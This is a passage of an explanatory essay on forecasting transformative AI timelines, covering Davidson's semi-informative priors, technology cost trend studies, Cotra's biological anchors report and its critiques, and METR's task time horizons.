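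Only the date changes in the calendar-year version. With 70 failures and ten years left, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. The research version gives 5% if growth is still 11%.

AI systems could also speed up research, but Davidson's projections assume that they don't add to the effective number of researchers. If they did, and the total amount of AI research ever done grew tenfold by 2036 instead of nearly threefold, his central research version would give about a 10% chance of AGI by that year. That is twice the original figure, but still much lower than the probability implied by forecasters who expect AGI by 2030.

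### Is progress a series of separate attempts?

Under the calendar-year version, AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, because the estimated chance falls with each year that passes without it. This is implausible, since research builds on earlier research, and in 1957 too much of the necessary work had not yet been done.

Davidson agrees and tests a version in which AGI requires several independent parts, each with its own unknown difficulty. The chance of AGI then starts near zero and rises, exceeding the chance in the simple version after 25 to 50 years. He keeps the chance of AGI in the first century at about 25% throughout. The chance by 2036 is 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with a hundred, compared with 4.2% in the simple version. When the steps must come in a fixed order, the yearly chances still agree within a factor of about two after fifty years.

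The results stay close because the person in isolation doesn't know how many parts researchers have finished, and perhaps only one remains. Someone who does know can get a very different answer. If a part is still missing after 64 years of work, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that researchers will complete it by 2036. If three such parts are missing and they are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.2^3, or 0.8%. Davidson warns that independence is a strong assumption, since it means that solving 997 of a thousand parts gives no reason for hope about the last three. His defence works for the question he set himself, but it doesn't help anyone with a view about what AI still lacks.

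### Ignoring what AI can do

The more serious limitation is that the method deliberately leaves out everything AI has achieved. Davidson says that some people consider this evidence the most important, and that the method is of little use where someone can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, has followed a steady trend, so nobody would forecast it by counting years of failure.

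In 2021 Davidson thought the limits of AI systems made AGI less likely in the next few years. They were not close to matching people at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research, and they didn't seem to be improving fast enough to catch up soon. That judgment is now five years old, so a forecaster today has to reassess it using current systems. He also thought other evidence made AGI more likely, including surveys in which AI researchers gave higher probabilities than he did.

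### The choice of starting probability

In a comment on LessWrong's copy of Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one reader calls the method useless. The reader argues that there was no clear "first trial" at building AGI, so it makes no sense to give one a probability, let alone to connect it with the success of later trials.

The first half of this objection is weaker than it looks, because the forecaster doesn't have to think about a first trial. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is the same as a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years, or an even chance in the first 299. People can reasonably argue about those numbers, but they will disagree, and Davidson accepts that others could reasonably differ from his estimates by a factor of three or more in either direction. In reply to readers' comments, he also conceded that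 knowing AGI had not arrived by 2020 may have influenced his range. If so, he counted some of the failures twice, and his estimates are too low.

Davidson's academic reviewers proposed other reference classes. One was ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the Moon. Another was how long technologies took to go from first idea to realisation, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson didn't work out the first-trial probabilities these would imply, but most would probably be lower than his.

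The economist Robin Hanson opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting papers that state all their assumptions at the start with papers that make readers search for them. Davidson's report is the second kind, because its 8% estimate depends on the 4.3% growth rate for a normal field and on the cost of a training run in 2036, neither of which is among the four inputs.

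Another reviewer was uncomfortable with expressing this kind of uncertainty as a single probability, because the same number can describe a coin known to be fair and a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Davidson's method distinguishes the two coins. Both have a 1/2 chance of heads on the first toss, but the fair coin has, in effect, infinitely many virtual successes and the unknown coin has one. After ten tails in a row, the chance of heads is still 1/2 for the fair coin but 1/12 for the other. The reviewer's point still applies to the headline figure of 8%, because readers can't judge from that figure alone how firmly to hold it, and the range of 1% to 18% is more informative.

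### Extraordinary events

After 64 years of failure, Davidson's method can still give AGI a 4% chance in the next sixteen. Davidson argues that it need not give a real chance to the arrival of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone, because a forecaster should choose different inputs for these. No serious scientific field is working on either, so the first-trial probability should be much lower. People tried to turn lead into gold for many centuries, so the count of failures should start earlier. The weight on impossibility should also be higher than for AGI, because human brains show that general intelligence can exist. And the resources going into alchemy are not growing, so there will be few new attempts.

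These replies are sensible, but they show how much the result depends on the inputs. Nothing in the formula separates AGI from alchemy, so the forecaster has to do that by choosing the inputs. Davidson suggests testing the method on the developments that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century, to see how often its probabilities were right. This would help, but he had not done it when he published the report.

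## How closely past technologies kept to their trends

Someone who can measure a technology's progress each year can extrapolate it instead of counting failures. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested how well this works on 53 technologies, including transistors, beer, solar panels and DNA sequencing. For each technology, the paper used costs before various past dates to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

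### Cost as a random walk

Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus or minus a random shock. Solar panels, for example, had a drift of 0.10, or about 10% a year. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage makes panels more expensive one year, the next year's fall starts from the higher price.

The forecast continues the latest cost at the average past drift. If the shocks have a standard deviation of *s*, and the forecaster estimates the drift from the last *n* yearly changes, the error *t* years ahead has a variance of about

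*s*²(*t* + *t*²/*n*).

The *t* term comes from the new shock that arrives each year. The *t*²/*n* term comes from misjudging the drift, which adds the same error every year. With five past changes (*n* = 5), the typical error is 1.1*s* after one year, 3.2*s* after five years and 10*s* after twenty.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 such forecasts, up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice what it predicts. They attribute this to shocks that tend to persist, so that one good year often follows another. A persistence parameter of 0.63 fits the errors well, but they chose that value for its fit, and direct estimates for the individual technologies average only about 0.25. The explanation is therefore less certain than the larger errors themselves. There was also some sign that progress was slower than forecast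 at horizons of more than 11 years.

The test probably makes trend forecasting look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear power. They judged this from the whole record, including the years used to test their forecasts. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies would keep improving.

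### From a cost to a date

The same model gives an arrival date. Suppose a technology has to improve by a distance *D* on the logarithmic scale, and that it improves by *m* a year on average with yearly noise *s*. The expected wait is *D*/*m* years. Over that time the shocks build up to a standard deviation of *s*√(*D*/*m*). Since the technology covers *m* a year, an error of that size moves the date by *s*√(*D*/*m*)/*m* years, so the variance of the arrival time is

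*D* · *s*²/*m*³.

(This is exact for a walk that moves continuously instead of in yearly steps.)

If a technology needs seven more doublings and improves by three doublings a year with a noise of one doubling, the expected wait is 7/3 years, or about 2.3 years. The variance is 7/27, so the standard deviation is about half a year.

Most of the 53 technologies were less steady than this. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also tended to have more noise. On their best-fitting line, the noise is 0.02 plus about three quarters of the drift. If the noise in the example were three quarters of the drift instead of a third, the standard deviation would be nearly 1.2 years. The table applies the formula to their estimates for six technologies, assuming that each has to become ten times cheaper.

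| Technology | Drift per year | Noise per year | Expected years to a tenfold fall in cost | Standard deviation in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 23 | 7 |
| Danish wind turbines | 0.04 | 0.05 | 58 | 9 |
| Aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 115 | 43 |

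These dates hold only if the forecaster knows the distance and the drift stays constant. In the seven-doubling example, a slowdown to one doubling a year would lengthen the wait from 2.3 years to seven. If the distance were uncertain by seven doublings either way, that would add a standard deviation of 2.3 years, more than four times as much as the noise adds.

For solar power, we can know how far the price has to fall to match a competitor's. Farmer and Lafond imagine a competitor that costs a third as much as solar panels did in 2013 and on average gets no cheaper. At a drift of 0.10, solar panels match its price after about 11 years, in 2024. By the formula, the standard deviation of that date is about five years even if the competitor's price never moves.

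### How the forecasts have done since

In 2013 solar panels cost $0.82 per watt. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a middle forecast of $0.30 for 2023, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about $0.07 to $1.25. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the typical 2023 price at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or roughly $0.23 in 2013 dollars, which is two or three years ahead of the middle forecast. The price fell within a range so wide that a miss would have been surprising, but it was also close to the middle forecast.

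Baumgärtner and Farmer report that forecasts of renewable costs made in this way have usually stayed within their 95% ranges. Farmer helped develop the method, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Still, it did better than the main alternative, the large energy and climate models behind many official scenarios, which long overestimated the future cost of renewables. Experts have also underestimated costs. For several decades, their forecasts for American nuclear power were about three times too low.

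Extrapolating even a good trend can produce a wrong forecast, as wind power shows. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen in almost three decades. If both patterns continue, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the total cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. Extrapolating the past decline in total cost would give a year when wind power reaches $20 per megawatt-hour, but under Baumgärtner and Farmer's forecast it never will.

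It is also unclear whether time or production drives these trends. Wright's law holds that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on production were only slightly better than forecasts based on time alone. Production has usually grown exponentially, so the two methods have mostly given the same predictions, but they differ if growth slows. For solar power in 2050, Baumgärtner and Farmer get $8 per megawatt-hour by extrapolating over time, and $12 to $15 by Wright's law in plausible scenarios. A forecaster who expects the inputs to AI to grow more slowly must also choose between the two methods, and past data will not show which one is right.

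A steady long-run trend can consist of irregular steps. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million records of electronic components to track the leading edge of 29 features, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They counted a rise of more than about 26% as a substantial advance. Of 63 episodes of such advances, 49 lasted a single year.

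They then tried to predict the next advance in a wider set of 204 features. Adding twenty market indicators, such as competition between manufacturers, to a feature's own history made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. Forecasts from the history alone were not much better than guessing, which would rank a feature that was about to advance above one that was not 50% of the time. They did so 54% of the time in 2009, for instance, and 62% in 2016.

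### Sudden jumps

Some technologies have jumped far ahead of their trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. It measured each jump by how many years earlier it came than the previous trend predicted. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a jump of 95 years.

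The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them of more than a century. Many of these were in trends too irregular to show what value to expect next. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. They had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so their rate of about one large, clear jump per trend per thousand years is a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

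The ten events include the first nuclear weapons. Explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs then multiplied that power by more than 2,000 (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for short messages, but it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

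Some jumps happened when steady progress passed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further every year, but they could not break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When two pilots first crossed without stopping, in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Grace thinks that someone who watched rockets improve could have predicted a similar jump from intercontinental missiles, because a missile has to travel at a certain speed to reach another continent. A sudden arrival can therefore be predictable if the forecaster follows the right trend and knows the threshold.

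Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace, which is a bigger problem for the crossing formula because a slope measured on AI systems could change too. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in fourteen of them at least one change coincided with a jump. The brightest artificial light, for example, had been getting brighter by about half a percent a year, but from the 1940s it brightened by an average of 90% a year for 65 years.

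The two AI trends in the study contained no jump of more than ten years. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition around the 2012 success of AlexNet, the neural network that drew wide attention to deep learning. This is weaker evidence of smoothness than it seems, because the study measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, which makes them rare in fast-moving fields. For a quantity that grows fourfold a year, as training compute has, a ten-year jump would be about a millionfold increase. Explosives had improved so slowly that even a doubling in power would have counted as a jump of centuries.

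### Whether inventions wait for their inputs

Costs can be tracked only once a technology exists, and TAI does not exist yet. The history of inventions gives some evidence on whether technologies appear when their inputs are ready. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor. Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that it was bound to come once railways and electric motors existed.

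The best-known case of multiple invention is the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office in 1876 a few hours before Elisha Gray, according to the writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025). In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter also cites the integrated circuit and the jet engine, and mentions that the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases by 1961. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton writes that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem.

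A near-tie between independent inventors suggests that, by the time the invention came, it had a high chance of arriving in any given year. If independent inventors make an invention at an average rate of one every fifty years once it is possible, the chance that a second follows within two years of the first is only 4%. At a rate of one a year, the chance is 86%. But a near-tie does not show how long the invention had already been possible, since the yearly chance may have been low for decades before people took an interest.

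A list of inventions that several people made independently also doesn't show how common such inventions are, as Potter points out, because it leaves out those that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several attempts to estimate this.

Other inventions seem to have come late. IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way* traces the bicycle to a two-wheeled machine that Karl Drais showed in Mannheim in 1817, which riders pushed along with their feet. The simple modern form, with two equal wheels and a chain, appeared only in the 1880s, more than half a century after the far more complicated steam locomotive. In another essay that (Roughly) Daily quotes, Potter gives the example of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose scientific and technical ingredients had been available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes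 combined them.

Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of technology, no longer finds the bicycle's late arrival surprising. He thinks materials, manufacturing methods and market size explain most of the delay. One of the analyses collected in Roots of Progress' *why did it take so long* attributes the late arrival of the wheel to its axle, which may have needed metal tools.

These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test. If a historian can always find a missing input after the fact, every invention will seem to have arrived as soon as its inputs were available. Ogburn and Thomas thought that nobody could know an invention in advance, even an inevitable one. Their evidence supports a threshold model of TAI, but it gives a forecaster no way to tell when the inputs are complete.

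### The level that AI needs

AI has some of the steady trends these studies describe. Farmer and Lafond's records of transistor and memory-chip prices each cover almost four decades of rapid decline. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares Wright's law to the "scaling laws" of neural networks, under which a model's error falls predictably as its size, data and training compute grow. These laws have held as inputs grew by five or six orders of magnitude.

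A solar forecaster can look up the price of competing electricity, and a rocket engineer can calculate the speed a missile needs to cross an ocean. AI researchers have no such figure for the compute or the error rate at which a model becomes transformative. The crossing formula can estimate when a training run of a given size will become affordable, but it can't give a date for TAI unless someone first estimates how large a run TAI requires.

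## Cotra's forecast from the growth of computing power

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra (2020) imagined transformative AI as one very large model, trained much as companies already trained theirs. She used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much compute the training would take, then worked out when a developer could afford it.

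### How much compute TAI would need

The brain proves that general intelligence can exist, so Cotra asked how much computing it took to make one. On her central estimate, a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. People take roughly a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach their peak productivity, so a lifetime of learning comes to

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

That is only about ten times what it took in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra set the requirement about a thousand times higher, because GPT-3 had already trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text and because babies may be born with abilities that a machine has to learn. She still found the higher estimate hard to believe, since several companies could have paid for a training run of that size and would have had strong reason to.

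At the other extreme, developers might have to repeat the whole search that evolution carried out. Animals have had nervous systems for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10^4 operations a second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

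Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, which use the formula

training compute = *F* × *H* × *N*.

*F* is the number of operations the model performs for each second of experience, which she put at 10^16, ten times the figure for the brain. *N* is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. *H* is the "effective horizon", meaning how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. According to a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a post by Cotra from 2022, her median for *N* was 22 trillion. With a horizon of 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours, the training compute is

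10^16 × (3 × 10^4) × (2.2 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^33 FLOP.

The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. If a model can learn everything it needs by predicting the next word, the horizon is about a second. If it has to practise mastering new skills, each example could last months, and training would take millions of times as much compute. Cotra therefore used three ranges of horizon. She also tried a version with long horizons and a model with only about 750 million adjustable numbers, matching the number of bytes in the human genome.

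The table shows the weight she gave each estimate. The medians come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the report.

| Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
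| Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

In the last case, Cotra assumed that TAI would not arrive this century. The median of the whole distribution is about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, roughly a hundred billion times the compute used to train GPT-3. All of these figures are for 2020 algorithms.

### When a developer could afford it

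Three trends make that requirement easier to meet over time. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the values Cotra chose for them. Cotra expected someone to spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until 2040 and grow more slowly afterwards, never exceeding 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three and a half years, depending on the row of the table.

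These trends are easiest to add up in orders of magnitude. A doubling is 0.3 orders of magnitude, so spending contributes 0.15 a year, cheaper compute 0.12 and better algorithms about 0.12. Together they raise effective compute by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold.

A simplified version of the calculation comes close to Cotra's date. The changes she made in 2022 imply that, in her original figures, a dollar would buy roughly 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26. Five years of better algorithms would make that equivalent to four times as many operations, which is still 7.3 orders of magnitude short of 3 × 10^34. Growth of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year would cover 5.9 of them by 2040, and slower growth after that would cover the rest by about 2045.

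The full model has a median of 2052, partly because of the 10% chance that none of the estimates is high enough. Cotra rounded this median to 2050. According to Epoch AI, the model gives an 8% chance of TAI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Other inputs she considered defensible gave very different answers. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her chance of TAI by 2036 as 2% with conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive ones.

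### Errors in the level and errors in the pace

As with the price of solar panels, the expected wait is the remaining distance divided by the yearly progress. If effective compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, a forecaster who is unsure of the required level by *u* orders is unsure of the date by *u*/*g* years. When growth is fast, a forecaster can therefore predict the decade in which TAI arrives while knowing very little about how much compute it requires. For example, a thousandfold error (three orders of magnitude) moves the date by about 4 years if effective compute grows fivefold a year (*g* = 0.7), but by 20 years if it grows by only 40% a year (*g* = 0.15).

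Cotra said that she knew very little about how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. Her medians for the shortest and longest horizons are five orders of magnitude apart, which is 13 years at her rate of growth. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her whole distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. Growth of 20 orders would take 51 years at that rate, or longer once spending reaches its limit. The comment questions whether the report should make anyone much more certain about the date, and Cotra's own numbers justify that doubt.

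Errors in the growth rate *g*, by contrast, shift the date more when there is further to go. The middle of Cotra's distribution is 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Growth covers that distance in 28 years at 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, and in 14 years at twice that rate. She would have had to misjudge the required level by a factor of about 300,000 to move the date by as much. A forecaster who is still far from the threshold should therefore spend at least as much effort on the growth rate as on the required level. Cotra spent less on the growth rate, and wrote that algorithmic progress was the input she had spent the least time on, out of her four main ones.

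### How the forecast has fared

Cotra was among the first to revise the forecast. In her 2022 update she moved her median from 2050 to 2040, mainly because she no longer thought that a transformative model had to do nearly everything a remote worker can do. She thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the automated researchers could then build the rest, and that a model could learn this work with short horizons. Going from the middle range of horizons to the shortest reduces the computing power needed for training by about two and a half orders of magnitude, or six years of growth at the pace she first assumed.

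Hadshar put inputs from superforecasters in a 2022 tournament into Cotra's model and got a later median, about 2090. The biggest reason was that the superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. They also expected the most expensive training run up to the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but a run had already cost more than that by mid-2023. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but when asked directly they gave 3.75%, so most of them evidently did not believe the model.

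In February 2026, Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks most of it held up. Progress came mainly from larger training runs, and Cotra was close on both spending and the price of compute. The simplified calculation above supports this, since it gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025, close to the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. He also found that dropping all of Cotra's anchors except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

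The forecast went wrong by underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra relied on the image recognition study that Davidson also used, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on anything so broad. Alexander thinks her estimate was too low because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced models could still be improved in many ways. He cites data from Epoch AI suggesting that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 times that Cotra assumed.

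The table repeats the simplified calculation with other rates from 2020 onwards and changes nothing else.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Where the rate comes from | When 3 × 10^34 FLOP becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra's choice | 2045 |
| 1.7-fold | The image recognition study, not slowed down | 2039 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's data | 2032 |
| 6-fold | The high end of the usual recent estimates | 2029 |

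Changing this one input moves the date by 13 to 16 years. John Crox did a fuller version of the exercise in 2025, using a later model by Davidson that also accounts for AI speeding up its own development. According to Alexander's review, that model gave a median date of 2043 with its original inputs, and Crox got 2030 after replacing them with Epoch AI's. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold a year for the same period.

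The corrected rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's 2022 estimate, which Hadshar cites, was that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability halved every nine months, which is about a 2.5-fold improvement a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests a far higher rate for matching an ability that some model already has. Commenters on that post discuss why its figure may not be comparable with the others. Recent models can do more computing while they answer a question, so they need less training for the same result, and the difference looks like better algorithms if only training is counted.

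Few people noticed the weakness at the time. In *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 post on the report, Alexander has its defenders reply to critics that the model isn't very sensitive to the term for algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that the term rested on a single paper about image classifiers, but mentioned this almost in passing while arguing that everything depended on Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. With a range that included threefold growth, Cotra's chance of TAI by 2030 would have been well above 8%.

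It is too early to say that Cotra's 2050 forecast was wrong, because TAI has not arrived. Alexander calls the date twenty years too late because most forecasters now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Those forecasters could also be wrong, so agreement with them does not validate a corrected model. Cotra was also forecasting TAI, which may come later than AGI. The evidence has refuted her projected path for effective compute. Someone who accepts her estimates of the required level now has to accept a date around 2030, provided that growth continues at this pace until then.

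### Whether the anchors mean anything

Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether in 2021. In Alexander's paraphrase in *Biological Anchors*, he said that people keep making such estimates and they have never worked. He predicted that two years before the end of the world, somebody would publish another one showing that AGI was thirty years away. He saw no reason why the computing done by worms as they evolved should tell us how much engineers will need, since evolution and engineers design things so differently. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant, much as nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 with any amount of money but many people could in 1920.

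Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report does not make. Cotra had not claimed that developers would build TAI by imitating the brain or evolution, or that her model captured everything relevant to the date. In Alexander's paraphrase, the report's defenders also say that the same method would have pointed to about 2050 if someone had used it years earlier. If so, this answers the joke about thirty years, because a fixed date gets closer each year instead of staying thirty years away, but it doesn't show that the date is right.

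Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was partly right. Yudkowsky expected TAI before 2050 because either the existing approach would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or a new one would replace it. The first seems to be happening, but Alexander doesn't think a new approach has appeared. Some of his critics replied that models that reason at length before answering are a new approach. They argue that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If they are right, a good part of recent progress came from something Cotra's model does not measure. But the compute needed for longer reasoning grows quickly, so this progress may have been a one-time gain on top of the trend.

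The same critics object to averaging the anchors. Rough estimates often work because their errors partly cancel. The product of five guesses, each off by a factor of two, will typically be off by a factor of less than five. This works for estimating the number of car dealerships in a country, where every guess is about something familiar. But Cotra's anchors are rival answers to one question, and possibly none of them is relevant. Even if the high and low ones cancel out, as Alexander says they do, that isn't evidence that the middle one is sound.

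David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's, found a more specific problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet the model uses the result as the requirement for 2020's algorithms and lowers it every year from then on. If the estimate belongs to 2000 instead, the calculation leaves out twenty years of progress. At Cotra's own rate, that would be 2.4 orders of magnitude, enough to shift the date by about six years. At threefold a year, it would be 9.5 orders, more than the whole gap that remained in 2025. Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this. It is the most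 serious objection to the forecast, because even a perfect estimate of algorithmic progress would have no definite starting point.

### Was the date chosen first?

One reader of Alexander's review suspects that Cotra's date didn't really come from her inputs. He suggests that a median around 2050 was soon enough to matter and far enough away to sound respectable, and that if her estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher, she would unconsciously have adjusted another input to compensate. As evidence, he notes that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed it mostly to further thought and conversation, and less to events.

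Alexander looked into this and came to believe it less. He says the image recognition study was practically the only usable source in 2020, and that Cotra's date would still have been far too late if she had adjusted the study's rate upwards. The table above supports him only in part, since her decision to slow the study's rate made her date six years later. Within two years she also found several other reasons to shorten her forecast, which suggests that the model could have produced an earlier date from the start. But she explained each choice, said which inputs she trusted least, and published a spreadsheet that let anyone change them. That would have been unwise if she were protecting a conclusion. She also revised her forecast before the release of ChatGPT, after which it became much easier to say in public that AI might arrive soon.

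### Under 1% by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a very different result in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They listed ten things that all have to happen by 2043, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
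| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry massively expands the supply of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% |
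| All ten | 0.4% |

Cotra's best guesses were 18% by 2036 and 47% by 2050, which implies about a third by 2043. That is about eighty times Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4%. Much of the gap arises because they were forecasting different events. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, as cheaply as people do and in quantities that matter to the whole economy. Cotra estimated only when a developer could afford to train the model, and she assumed that nothing would interrupt progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of a list of conditions, and their result rises to 3.8% if the list leaves out robots, the expansion of chips and power, and avoiding five possible disruptions. The remaining ninefold difference reflects disagreement about algorithms, learning and running costs.

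Most of that disagreement comes from the 16% estimate for running costs. Better algorithms make models cheaper to run as well as to train, so anyone who underestimates algorithmic progress, as Cotra did, will probably also set this estimate too low.

Multiplying many probabilities also makes the result very sensitive to small differences in judgment. Ten steps at 58% each give the same 0.4%, though 58% sounds cautious for any one of them. Ten steps at 80% give 11%, and at 90% they give 35%. People tend to avoid figures like 97% even where they are justified. The later probabilities should also be high if the earlier steps have succeeded. If AI could already learn any job faster than a person and work for less than $25 an hour, investors would have an overwhelming reason to pay for more chips, and the AI could help design the robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did make each estimate conditional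 on the steps before it, but 46% for the chips and 60% for the robots still seem low for such a world.

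## Forecasts from trends in what AI can do

Cotra extrapolated what developers put into AI, then had to guess how much would be enough for transformative AI. Forecasters can also extrapolate what AI systems can do. For years this was hard because models soon got nearly everything right on each new test, and nobody could compare their scores with scores on the harder test that replaced it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got around this problem by rating every task by how long it takes a person.

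In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) measure AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The researchers found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

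### How METR measures a horizon

Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the group updates as it tests new models, explains that a logistic curve then relates the model's success to the human time. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person a time *t* is

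1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* is larger the more sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). When METR first measured GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported, was only 25 minutes.

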